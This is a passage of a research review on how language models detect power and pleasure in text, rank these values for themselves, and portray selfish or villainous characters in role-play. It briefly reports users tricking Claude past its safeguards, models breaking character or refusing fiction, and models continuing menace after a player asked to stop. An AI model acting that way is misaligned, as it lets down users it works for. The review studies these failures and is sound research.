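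Yeste and Rosso trained two sizes of DeBERTa, a text-classifying network, on 44,758 labelled sentences and compared them with three chat models that received only a definition of each value. The table gives the best F1 that any of these systems reached on the 14,569 test sentences. The last column gives the F1 expected from frequency alone, based on a straight line fitted to F1 against the logarithm of the number of sentences for all 19 values.

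| Value | Test sentences | Best F1 | Expected from frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power: resources | 805 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Power: dominance | 631 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Face | 267 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Hedonism | 125 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Tradition | 196 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Self-direction: action | 512 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 195 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The line's typical error is about 0.11, so neither form of power stands out, nor do hedonism and face, though face has the largest shortfall of the four. Two inoffensive values, avoiding upsetting other people and choosing one's own actions, have the largest shortfalls in the whole list. Systems have trouble with values that people express indirectly, whether or not those values are contested.

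Mistral Large, a chat model that read two sentences of context on either side, scored best on hedonism, although the chat models did worse overall than the best network trained on examples. Such a network has few sentences about pleasure to learn from, and a chat model doesn't depend on them. Still, if training to be harmless had made chat models unable to recognise pleasure, one of them would be unlikely to score best on hedonism.

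Context matters a great deal for recognising hedonism. For example, *They stayed until dawn* could describe a party or a night shift. When Yeste and Rosso gave the smaller DeBERTa the surrounding document instead of a single sentence, its F1 for hedonism rose by 0.10, the largest gain for any value. This may help explain why their *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) found hedonism among the worst-recognised values and both forms of power among the best.

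The wording of the definitions also matters. Yeste and Rosso wrote a small handbook that defined the values and contrasted neighbouring ones, and a search program added the two most relevant entries to each request. When the three chat models also had the full document, the entries helped each of them most with power over resources. At least part of their difficulty with wealth therefore came from uncertainty about what the category covered.

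In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), researchers revised a labeller's definitions until its labels agreed reasonably well with people's (a kappa of about 0.6). The labeller's definition of hedonism excludes comfort, balance and stress relief unless enjoyment is the main goal. A moral about finding balance in life would therefore not count as hedonism, though it might under a looser definition. GPT-4o and Gemini differed widely over how many story morals expressed pleasure, possibly because one applied a looser definition than the other.

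### GPT-4o finds dominance where people don't

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,079 Americans of how strongly 5,211 posts on X expressed each of the 19 values, on a scale from 0 to 6. Participants agreed very little. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.20, where 1 would mean that they put the values in the same order. The correlation between a person's ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.17. It rose to 0.29, higher than the correlation between two people, after Epstein and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on the average ratings of 600 posts.

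GPT-4o had also rated the posts beforehand, so that the researchers could include enough examples of rare values. For each value, the next table compares people's average rating of the posts that GPT-4o scored 4 or higher with their average rating of the other posts.

| Value | People's average, posts GPT-4o scored high | People's average, other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 2.46 | 0.96 |
| Face | 1.17 | 0.76 |
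| Power: resources | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Power: dominance | 0.47 | 0.37 |

GPT-4o and the participants had a broadly similar idea of pleasure. Participants found almost no dominance in any of the posts, including those that GPT-4o scored high, so GPT-4o had low precision on dominance but can't have missed much that people noticed. For face, the difference between the posts GPT-4o scored high and the rest was also small compared with the difference for pleasure.

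The method may have lowered the human ratings. Participants first judged broad groups of values, and rated the narrower values within a group only if they had marked that group. Someone who did not think a post was about the self would never have rated it for dominance.

How much participants cared about dominance, resources or achievement also helped to predict whether they found that value in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. A panel of ambitious readers might therefore set a different standard for power than a panel of modest ones. How much participants cared about hedonism did not predict whether they found it, although Republicans found it more often than other participants did.

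*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a test of another language-model labeller on 4,503 of these posts. The labeller's typical error against the average human rating was 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for an individual person. That is a good result, but the figure combines all the values, so the labeller could still be weak on a rare one.

### Guessing someone's values from a month of chat

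A model was less accurate on wealth and image in a harder task. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a bot for about a month. A model then used the conversations to predict how each person would answer Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large misses more heavily, averaged 0.25 over the 19 values. It was 0.33 for hedonism and 0.23 for dominance, but only 0.11 for power over resources and 0.07 for face.

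The model's predictions were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. One participant rated the importance of being wealthy 5 out of 6, but the model predicted 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. Another had enjoyed provoking reactions from the bot, and the model predicted 5 for wanting to control people, but he had answered 2. A third had said she was embarrassed to exist, and the model gave her the top score for avoiding public shame. She chose 3 and explained that she didn't much care what others thought of her.

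The model underestimated one person's wish for wealth and overestimated two others' concern for control and image. With 20 participants, the figures for individual values are rough. The task also differs from recognising a value in a text, because people may want money without mentioning it to a chatbot, which would leave the model nothing to recognise.

### Song lyrics, where pleasure is common

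How rare hedonism is depends on the kind of text. In *Towards Estimating Personal Values in Song Lyrics*, Demetriou, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked about 600 Americans to rate the values of the speaker in 360 song lyrics. Hedonism generally ranked at or near the top, followed by stimulation and self-direction, then achievement and power. Benevolence and universalism were among the lower-ranked values. This is nearly the reverse of how people rank the values in their own lives.

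Demetriou and colleagues compared these ratings with those from older methods, such as counting words from a dictionary of values, but did not test a chat model. The best method's rankings matched people's only moderately. Because the results are for whole songs, they don't show whether it missed pleasure in particular. Lyrics would be a good test for chat models because hedonism is common in them, so rarity would not explain a low score for it. The human ratings would also be a reliable standard, since each lyric had about 27 raters and averages from as few as 15 were nearly the same, although people often disagreed about individual songs.

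### Models mark more moral content than annotators do

Other researchers label texts with five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. None of them corresponds to power or pleasure. Authority comes closest to power, but it concerns respect for legitimate rank, so it has more in common with conformity and tradition than with wanting to be in charge. These studies can still show whether chat models tend to miss moral foundations that people find in a text.

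In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick label moral content in tweets, Reddit comments and news. Because human annotators often disagreed, they estimated the correct labels statistically, giving more weight to annotators who seemed more reliable. On average, the models missed 19.4 per cent of the moral content, while the annotators missed 52.7 per cent. But the models raised more false alarms, at 16.1 per cent compared with 10.1 per cent. For authority, the models missed about 20 per cent and the annotators about 55 per cent.

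Some of the extra labels are debatable. In one post, the writer scolds the owner of a missing cat for not calling the police. No annotator found any moral content in it, but Claude labelled it for care, fairness and authority, choosing authority because the post mentions the police. Skorski and Landowska treat this as moral content the annotators missed, though a stricter reader could call it a false positive. They selected similar cases for an independent expert to review, and the expert sided with the models in most of them.

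The low rate of misses also depends on how researchers define a correct label. In an earlier study, Skorski and Landowska counted a foundation as present if even one annotator had marked it, and by that standard the models missed more than expected. A moral about power that only one reader in three draws from a novel would also count under that standard, and models are most likely to miss this kind of reading.

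## Do models rank power and pleasure low as values of their own?

Most chat models rate power below average among their own values, and pleasure slightly below average, but people do the same. In the most careful test so far, models on average put power eighth of the ten values, while people put it last. A model's ranking also poorly predicts which values will be missing from the morals it draws from stories.

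Researchers measure a model's priorities in three main ways. They give it a questionnaire written for people, ask it to rate realistic pieces of advice, or look for values in the replies it writes. Questionnaires are the simplest, but the standard ones are probably in the training data, so models may repeat memorized answers.

### Advice that power-minded people agree with

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, built new test items from 104 everyday requests for advice, taken from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum and a newspaper advice column. They had GPT-4o write five contrasting replies to each. 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each reply, and filled in one of Schwartz's questionnaires. A reply became a power item if people who valued power more tended to rate it higher, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

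These items often don't mention the value they measure. One power item advises a lonely person to contact family, old friends or colleagues. People who valued power or achievement tended to agree with it, and people who valued benevolence tended not to. Han and colleagues had first asked GPT-4o to write replies expressing a particular value, but only 9 of 80 appealed to people who held that value. Its reply expressing power advised the same lonely person to join influential circles to raise their standing, which Han and colleagues found forced. A low power score therefore means that a model disagrees with advice that power-minded people tend to like, not necessarily that it rejects power as a subject.

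Some of the items probably measure nothing. With 46 raters, a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction arises by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues tested 5,200 pairings of a reply with a value, so roughly 220 would have reached that threshold even if values had no effect on the ratings. The actual number was 549. Most of the correlations are probably real, but the noise will pull models' scores towards zero and make their preferences look weaker than they are.

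The 44 models rated the replies in response to six versions of the prompt, on the same six-point scale as the people. A model's score for a value is its average rating of that value's items minus its average rating of all items. A model that averages 3.1 on power items and 3.4 on all items scores −0.3 for power. The table averages the published scores over all 44 models and compares the resulting ranking with the human ranking from Schwartz and Bardi's national samples.

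| Value | Rank among people | Rank among models | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 1 | +0.42 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | +0.29 |
| Self-direction | 2= | 3 | +0.27 |
| Universalism | 2= | 4 | +0.22 |
| Stimulation | 8 | 5 | +0.07 |
| Conformity | 5 | 6 | +0.05 |
| Hedonism | 7 | 7 | −0.09 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | −0.15 |
| Achievement | 6 | 9 | −0.25 |
| Tradition | 9 | 10 | −0.32 |

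The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Only six models scored above zero for power, and five of those were very small. But power was the lowest value for only two models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, while tradition was the lowest for half of the 44 models.

Compared with the human ranking, the models' ranking shows no tilt against power or pleasure. Pleasure has the same rank in both lists, and power is two places higher among models. Achievement has the clearest drop, at three places. This comparison is rough, because the people in Schwartz and Bardi's samples rated abstract principles, while the models rated advice. Han and colleagues have the data for a better one, since their participants rated the same replies as the models. Scoring those participants in the same way as the models would show whether people also lean away from the power items, and by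 how much.

### All 44 models had chat training

Han and colleagues think the models' priorities probably come from instruction tuning and safety training. They didn't test this, because none of the 44 models was a base model. They call some models "base" only to distinguish the ordinary version of a chat model from one that reasons before it answers.

Their scores do show that chat training alone doesn't produce a low power score. The smallest Qwen2.5 chat model scored +0.11 for power, and the largest one tested scored −0.37. Scores for the Llama 3.1 chat models went from −0.04 to −0.29 as model size increased. Larger models may learn more from the training, or they may distinguish more sharply between replies. A score near zero can mean a model rates nearly everything alike, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, with all ten of its scores between −0.03 and +0.07.

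Reasoning before answering also changed some scores. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned first, its benevolence score rose from 0.65 to 0.95 and its hedonism score fell from 0.05 to −0.14. Its power score hardly changed, going from −0.35 to −0.37.

### A survey of 106 models

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 106 models, including base models. They used 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll that covers religion, politics, economics and social life, and asked them in 625 invented situations that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk and social rank. The whole project took about 31.8 million queries. They used votes from five chat models to decide which of Schwartz's values each question concerned. They then averaged the answers for each value, both for the models and for about 95,000 people who had taken the survey.

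They list the top three values of 22 prominent models. Stimulation is the most common, appearing for 15 models, and hedonism appears for 11, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Power is in the top three for only one model, a small version of Tencent's Hunyuan, and security for none. These results contradict Value Portrait's on pleasure and security but match them on power, which isn't a priority in either.

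For people, the same method ranks power second, behind universalism. But surveys designed to measure Schwartz's values consistently rank power last, so the method is probably measuring something else. This weakens the evidence that models care much less about power than people do. The voting models' labels are a likely cause of the discrepancy. All five models counted a question about the importance of friends towards stimulation and conformity, although friendship belongs under benevolence.

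The claim that leading models resemble a human type with an "extreme power orientation" has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues sorted people into five types and found that this type was the closest match for 10 of the 22 models. But none of those ten models has power among its top three values. They presumably match the type because it also scores high on stimulation and self-direction.

Chat training clearly changes models' answers, but it doesn't reliably bring them closer to people's or push them further away. Zhang and colleagues placed each model on a two-dimensional map of value profiles and measured its distance from the human average. Among the 24 Qwen and Llama models they measured both before and after chat training, the distance grew in 13 and shrank in 11. It rose from 1.7 to 7.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 5.6 to 1.8 for Qwen3 8B. Each distance combines all ten values,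 so it can't show whether power or pleasure became less important.

### People endorse national security and models reject it

The high rank of security in Value Portrait is also hard to reconcile with the results of another study. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) compared 112 people from seven countries with five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 56 specific values. The models largely rejected national security, which people often endorsed.

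The broader value covers family safety, health and social order as well as national security. A model can favour advice that keeps a family safe without treating national defence as relevant to its work. Shen and colleagues also asked people how far an AI system helping a doctor, a teacher, a novelist or a social worker should align with each value, not how much they held that value themselves. In one example prompt for models, they instead asked how strongly the model would agree with each value if the model came from the United States. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the wording. The human sample was also small, with four people for each combination of country and setting.

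In their comments, participants regarded ambition, wealth and enjoying life as irrelevant to AI, and many wanted it to stay neutral and subordinate to people. A model that disclaims any interest in wealth may therefore be giving the answer people want from an AI. That answer describes the model's role as an assistant, and the model could still recognise greed as the subject of a novel.

### Values a model endorses but leaves out of its advice

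A model's stated values only weakly predict the values in its own advice. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* tested this with GPT-4o on 4,941 requests for guidance. For each request, GPT-4o first stated whether a good adviser should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's values. It then wrote one reply directly and another after four steps of reasoning. A second model labelled the values in both replies.

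The researchers measured how well the models' replies matched their stated values, using an F1 score averaged over the three possible stances. GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it replied directly and 0.42 when it reasoned first, compared with about 0.30 for random guessing. Reasoning also lowered the score for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o's stated stance was often to encourage benevolence and self-direction, yet its replies matched that stance little better than chance, so a model may rank a value high without expressing it in what it writes.

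The researchers compared GPT-4o's reasoning with its final replies and counted a value as suppressed if it appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply. If power came up in the reasoning for 100 requests and 80 of those replies left it out, its suppression rate would be 80 per cent. Power, achievement and stimulation had high rates, while security and universalism carried over into the reply more often. Since GPT-4o's reasoning had already mentioned power in these cases, the omissions evidently weren't caused by a failure to recognise that it was relevant.

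This suggests avoidance, but the measure has two weaknesses. First, it counts any value mentioned in the reasoning, even one GPT-4o mentions only to reject. If GPT-4o reasons that someone would lose a friend by chasing a promotion and then advises them only to call the friend, the measure counts power or achievement as suppressed. Second, the prompt defined all ten values, which may have led GPT-4o to mention some it would otherwise have ignored.

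The researchers did not give human advisers the same task, and people might also think about status without mentioning it. They suggest that training after the base-model stage teaches models to filter out self-interested values. This is plausible, but they did not test a base model.

Real conversations offer a check on these artificial tasks. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used Anthropic's records of about 308,000 conversations with Claude to identify the values in its replies. The most common were practical ones such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Dominance was rare, and Anthropic attributed it mainly to users who had tricked Claude into dropping its safeguards. This fits the view that Claude doesn't promote power by default. But requests for help with an essay or a spreadsheet give Claude little reason to promote power, so we can't tell from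 these counts whether it leaves power out when the subject calls for it.

### Does a low rank predict a missing moral?

If models left the values they rank low out of their readings, tradition and achievement should be missing from their story morals at least as often as power. We can check this directly for GPT-4o, because Han and colleagues and Wu and Piper both tested it. The scores below are averages for the three dated versions of GPT-4o in Value Portrait. The last two columns repeat how often each value appeared in people's morals and in GPT-4o's, according to each labeller.

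| Value | GPT-4o's own score | People's morals → GPT-4o's, labelled by GPT-4o (%) | People's morals → GPT-4o's, labelled by Gemini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | −0.43 | 1.2 → 1.0 | 11.1 → 3.1 |
| Achievement | −0.30 | 3.6 → 2.0 | 14.3 → 17.3 |
| Power | −0.27 | 2.7 → 1.5 | 7.3 → 2.0 |
| Hedonism | −0.12 | 3.1 → 1.0 | 9.2 → 6.6 |

Power fits the prediction, and so does tradition if Gemini's labels are right. Achievement doesn't fit well, because GPT-4o rates it slightly lower than power, but by Gemini's labels its morals express achievement more often than people's do. Hedonism doesn't fit well either, because GPT-4o is nearly neutral about it but, by both labellers' labels, mentions it less often than people do. Popular values fit better. GPT-4o rates benevolence, security and self-direction above average and expresses all three in its morals more often than people do. But Wu and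 Piper's prompt asks for widely accepted values, which could by itself explain why GPT-4o expresses these three more often.

A reader can rank a value low and still notice it in a text. People rank power last, yet they drew lessons about it from the novels in Wu and Piper's study more often than the models did. Individual differences may still matter, since people's own concern for dominance helped predict whether they saw dominance in the posts that Epstein and colleagues showed them.

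The same could be true of models, and it would be simple to test. Value Portrait already reports power scores for 44 models, ranging from +0.11 to −0.44. If the same is true, the models with the lowest scores should mention power least when all 44 draw morals from the same stories about ambition. The comparison would have to control for model size, because larger models tend to have lower power scores and may also read stories differently for other reasons.

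## How well do models write selfish, ambitious and villainous characters?

Chat models portray selfish and villainous characters less faithfully than kind ones, even when the prompt spells out what the character wants. The gap is consistent but modest, and some evidence suggests that scheming is harder for models to portray than dominance or cruelty. The gap grew after preference optimisation in the one model family that researchers have compared at several stages of training.

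Role-play is a more direct test than drawing a moral from a novel. Readers can disagree about whether a novel supports a lesson about power, but if a prompt describes a queen with an insatiable ambition for power, a model has to express that ambition to play her faithfully. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because it wouldn't show what the model expresses by default.

### Eight hundred characters on four moral levels

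In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a test called Moral RolePlay from 800 characters in 325 scenes, mostly from well-known novels, with 200 characters at each of four moral levels. Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*, make up the first level, and people who mean well but have flaws make up the second. Egoists put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. Villains, such as the boy king Joffrey Baratheon, set out to hurt others. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the levels and gave each character several traits from a fixed list.

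The prompt cast each model as an expert actor playing a named character, required everything it wrote to fit that persona, and gave the character's profile and the scene. The acting frame was meant to show that the model was performing, so that a poor result would be less likely to reflect a refusal to write the material. A language model then listed the places where the performance contradicted the profile and rated the severity of each contradiction from 1 to 5.

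The table gives the average fidelity score for each level, where a higher score means a more faithful performance. It also lists four of the most common traits and how many of the 200 characters at each level had each one.

| | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fidelity score | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Ambitious | 35 | 31 | 106 | 97 |
| Selfish | 0 | 5 | 100 | 60 |
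| Manipulative | 0 | 6 | 135 | 154 |
| Cruel | 0 | 0 | 41 | 181 |

The largest drop in scores, 0.43 points, is between the egoists and the level above them. Villains score only 0.09 lower than egoists, although more than four times as many of them are cruel. If models mainly avoided portraying harm, villains should have scored much lower than egoists. Egoists are more ambitious, more selfish and more manipulative than characters in the level above, so the averages can't show which of these traits causes the drop. Only ambition and selfishness are close to the values of power and achievement.

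How often these characters appear in fiction doesn't explain the fall either. Villains make up 2.6 per cent of the nearly 55,000 portrayals from which Yi and colleagues drew their test, but egoists make up 27.5 per cent, slightly more than paragons.

Reasoning before answering didn't help. Across seven models that can answer with or without reasoning, reasoning lowered the average score for egoists from 2.74 to 2.69 and for villains from 2.59 to 2.57. DeepSeek V3.1 improved on villains, from 2.71 to 2.82, but GLM-4.5 dropped from 2.69 to 2.55. Changing the prompt from "you are playing the role of" to "you are the character of" made almost no difference.

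### What a fall of 0.43 points amounts to

Yi and colleagues calculated each character's score with this formula:

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dm + 0.15 × T

D is the sum of the severity ratings for all the character's inconsistencies, Dm is the highest single rating, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for longer performances having more room for mistakes. Suppose a character speaks four times and the rater finds two inconsistencies, rated 3 and 1. D is 4 and Dm is 3, so the score is 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6, or 3.3.

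One extra inconsistency of the mildest kind lowers the score by at least half a point, more than the entire drop in score from flawed-but-good characters to egoists. Speaking three fewer turns would lower it by 0.45. Yi and colleagues don't report how many turns the characters on each level spoke, so egoists and villains could have scored lower partly because they spoke fewer turns.

Yi and colleagues state no minimum score, but their formula gives both characters a score above zero even in their worst example, a scene between two villains in which the rater deducted 16 points from Claude Opus 4.1. The formula applies to one character at a time, and each villain accounts for 8 of the 16 points. Before the bonus for turns, one scores 0.5 and the other 0.6. If all 16 points counted against one character, the score would be −3.5 before the bonus, and the character would have to speak 24 times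 to get above zero.

### Shouting in place of scheming

The two villains in that scene are Maeve, a fairy queen who gets her way by charm and deception, and Erawan, a paranoid and strategic king. In the original story, Maeve tries to seduce Erawan to get into his tower. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, wrote a wary exchange of smiles and provocations in which neither reveals much. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve insults Erawan and reveals where a key is hidden, and Erawan shoves her and threatens to send her home in pieces.

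Claude's version has plenty of dominance but lacks concealment. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression, but they did not test this. Alternatively, scheming may be harder to write because the author has to keep track of what each character knows, wants and hides. Jean Valjean's scene doesn't require this, because he can state his dilemma aloud.

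The penalties for individual traits only partly support this idea. Among the negative traits that Yi and colleagues single out, the rater deducted most for hypocritical (3.55) and deceitful (3.54) villains. But the penalty for manipulative villains was 3.39, slightly below the average of 3.41 for negative traits. Positive traits averaged 3.16, so the range is narrow.

Some of the figures don't fit a simple aversion to vice. Loyalty drew a higher penalty (3.43 in paragons and 3.74 in villains) than cruelty did in villains (3.33). The penalty for ambition was 3.51 in villains but 3.03 in flawed-but-good characters, the same as for resilience. The 3.03 is a rough figure, based on only 31 characters, but it suggests that models can write ambition well enough when the ambitious person is decent. Characters have about six traits each, so a penalty linked to one trait may be due to another.

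Dominance alone doesn't seem to make a villain hard for models to write. Monsieur Bamatabois, a minor bully in *Les Misérables* whose traits include cruelty, arrogance and dominance, had the lowest penalty of any villain, at 0.28. Rat, in *The Way of Shadows*, is also cruel and dominant but had one of the highest, at 3.86. Unlike Bamatabois, Rat is manipulative, but so are three of the five easiest villains.

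A better test would separate deceit from self-interest by comparing selfish but frank characters, such as a tycoon who tells everyone he wants to be the richest man in town, with kind but deceitful ones, such as a spy protecting a family. If models played the tycoon well and the spy badly, their difficulty would be with deceit, and Moral RolePlay would provide little evidence about how they portray the pursuit of power.

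### Claude models did badly, but so did others

Yi and colleagues ranked 18 models or model versions by how well they wrote villains. GLM-4.6 came first with 2.96, followed by DeepSeek V3.1 in its reasoning mode with 2.82 and Kimi K2 with 2.79. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.56 and Claude Opus 4.1 2.48. Qwen3-Max came last with 2.33. All the models are from 2025 or shortly before, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones.

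Skill at general conversation did not predict these results well. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked second and GLM-4.6 tenth. Claude models have a reputation for strict safety training, so Yi and colleagues treat their low rankings at writing villains as strong evidence that such training weakens this skill.

The scores are weaker evidence than the ranking suggests. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.75 points between paragons and villains, more than the average of 0.59, but Grok 4 Fast, which has no particular reputation for caution, also fell by 0.75. The companies' models differ in more than safety training, including size and training data. Yi and colleagues did not test a base model or report checking the rater's scores against people's judgements. In the version published in July 2026, they add that their results may not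 apply to other languages or to characters outside literature.

### One model before and after preference optimisation

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, January 2026) comes closer to testing the cause. The researchers wrote matching profiles for 211 characters, 109 from existing films, dramas and animations and 102 newly invented. GPT-4o classed 106 as moral and 105 as immoral, and people who checked 40 of the profiles agreed with 90 per cent of its labels.

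All five models tested played the immoral characters worse. In single-question interviews, scored out of 5, the gap ranged from 0.20 to 0.35. In scenes with three characters and 18 turns, it ranged from 5.9 to 9.2 points, with average scores between about 19 and 45. It made little difference whether a character was famous or invented, or whether the profile was a list or a narrative. The invented characters are a useful check because a model can't have seen them in training.

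Jun and colleagues then ran the scenes on three successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, a model whose developers release its intermediate versions. The first had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The second added preference optimisation with DPO, and the third added training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. In the table, a scene is "immoral" if at least two of its three characters were immoral.

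| Version of OLMo 3.1 | Fidelity, moral scenes | Fidelity, immoral scenes | Gap in fidelity | Gap in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 | 4.53 |
| After DPO | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 | 7.63 |
| After the third stage | 15.24 | 7.58 | 7.66 | 6.53 |

After DPO, the model's fidelity to immoral profiles fell by almost half, while its fidelity to moral ones rose slightly. The quality of its stories improved for both kinds of scene, so a general decline in its writing can't explain the drop. The difficulty of writing villains can't explain it either, because the model played the same characters before and after. This is the best evidence so far that preference optimisation makes models less faithful to selfish or malicious characters.

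The comparison is limited to one model family and doesn't include a base model. The overall score, which also covers how human the characters seem and how good the story is, already had a significant gap after SFT. Some of the disadvantage therefore predates DPO and came from SFT, the base model's training text, or the difficulty of the parts. Although the gap in fidelity was significant after DPO but not before, Jun and colleagues don't report a test of whether the two gaps differ from each other.

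GPT-4o did the scoring, so it might have given villains lower scores for being unpleasant. To test this, Jun and colleagues generated text with a method that strengthens the influence of the immoral parts of a profile. If GPT-4o were penalizing villainy, scores should have dropped, but the fidelity score of Qwen3-8B's immoral scenes rose from 6.39 to 14.38. With default generation, human raters also rated the moral characters higher, by half a point out of 5 for one model and a quarter of a point for another, though only one person rated each sample.

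The same experiment suggests that most of what the models had left out was harmless. A safety classifier flagged 0.3 per cent of the lines Qwen3-8B wrote for immoral characters before the change and 0.7 per cent after it. A model can evidently write much more convincing villains without giving dangerous advice.

### Manner survives better than motive

Jun and colleagues found that scores for traits such as extraversion held up as more immoral characters joined a scene. Scores fell most steeply for the part of the profile that covers motivations, especially a character's goals and morality. A wish for power or status would appear there, so this finding is more relevant to contested values than the overall gap is.

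They also had a model rewrite character profiles to reverse the characters' morality. Turning moral characters immoral lowered the scene scores of the largest Qwen3 model they tested from 38.1 to 15.9. Changing only the characters' goals lowered them to 26.0. Turning immoral characters moral raised scores only from 29.7 to 33.1.

The first drop is suspiciously large. If immorality were the only cause, the rewritten characters should have scored about 29.7, as the original immoral ones did. They scored nearly 14 points lower, perhaps because the new motives fitted badly with the rest of the profile or with the scene. The rewrites support the claim that motives matter, but they probably exaggerate the size of the effect.

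*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly found that models playing personas from earlier eras often retracted the false beliefs of the persona's time when challenged, but kept speaking as the persona. Llama 3.3 70B defended those beliefs 62 per cent of the time after intensive character training, compared with 14 per cent after simpler fine-tuning on the persona. Giving up a false belief is different from giving up a selfish goal, and a model may drop the belief because its training rewards accuracy. But both results suggest that a model can sound like a character while being only weakly committed to what the character thinks and wants.

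### Leaving the role, and staying in it too long

Some models break character when asked to play a villain. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) had a language model pose as a series of video-game players and talk to three chat models cast as the game's antagonist. The rules required the antagonist to stay menacing and in character, but to ease off when a player signalled for it. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73 per cent of conversations. Qwen3-32B carried on past the player's signal in 58 per cent, and Gemma 4 31B did so in 62 per cent.

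The simulated players were meant to provoke failures, so these rates don't describe ordinary play. Claude's lapses were concentrated in conversations where the player tried to pause the scene or step outside the story. Many may therefore have been overreactions to a request to stop, which would make them weak evidence of how Claude handles menace. Still, two of the three models readily kept up the threatening behavior, so not all chat models avoid playing an antagonist.

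A model can also stay in the role but make a choice the character wouldn't. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which the interests of an ordinary job, hobby or family role conflict with an ethical principle. A trade compliance officer, for example, has to decide whether to report a minor problem that would delay an urgent shipment. Twelve models sided with the role less than half the time. GPT-4.1 sided with it most often, in 59 per cent of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 least often, in 13 per cent.

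It's unclear how often the ethical choice was out of character. GPT-4o wrote the role's values to oppose the ethical ones, but reporting problems is a compliance officer's job, so a conscientious officer would report the shipment. Lai and colleagues didn't ask people to make the same choices. If most people in that role would also report the shipment, the models' choices are consistent with how a person would interpret the role.

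### Models trained on fiction

Another approach is to train a model on novels, which include dishonest and selfish characters. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, trained a model on about 6,000 out-of-copyright books. They prepared a prompt and a plan for each book, and the model learned to expand the prompt into the plan and then the plan into the book's original text. They argue that fiction depends on deception, moral ambiguity and unreliable narrators, all of which assistant training discourages.

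Their model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality in their evaluation. This fits their argument but doesn't establish it, because the model also learned to plan whole books and to imitate published prose, and either could explain the better writing. Testing the model on the egoists in Moral RolePlay would be more informative. Yi and colleagues have also offered the more than 50,000 portrayals they didn't use in the test as training material for models that play such characters.

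### Pleasure, and what developers forbid

None of these studies tests hedonism. Their villains want power, revenge or money, and a character who lives for good food and leisure would probably count as flawed but good. The poor results for villains therefore aren't evidence about hedonism.

Sexual pleasure is a special case because developers have written rules about it. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, allowed erotica only in appropriate contexts, such as creative work, and prohibited sexual content involving minors in every context. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 also forbids sexual material involving children, but it treats refusing to engage with fiction as excessive caution. It adds that role-play set up by the user doesn't count as lying, so if later Claude models still write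 unconvincing liars, a written rule against deceit in fiction wouldn't explain it.

A model that cuts away before a sex scene may therefore be doing what its developer asked, or applying the exception for creative work too narrowly. No such rule covers a character who enjoys a feast, sleeps until noon or wants to be admired. If models leave out these details when the story calls for them, the omission is more likely to be unintended.

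A method from Zierstek and colleagues could help show whether chat models leave out only what the rules restrict. They score every scene in their novels from 0 to 100 on seven features, including romantic and erotic content. Researchers could add a score for other pleasures and compare chat models' stories with human stories written from the same plans.

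## What changes between a base model and its chat version?

Chat training makes a model's fiction calmer, more even and more predictable, and it changes the stances a model takes on disputed questions. It is unknown whether it also removes expressions of power and pleasure, because no published study seems to have scored power, hedonism, benevolence and security in matched output from a base model and its chat version. The closest studies measured emotion in stories, originality in poems, the predictability of sentences, stances on political topics, and compassion for animals.

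### The same network before and after training

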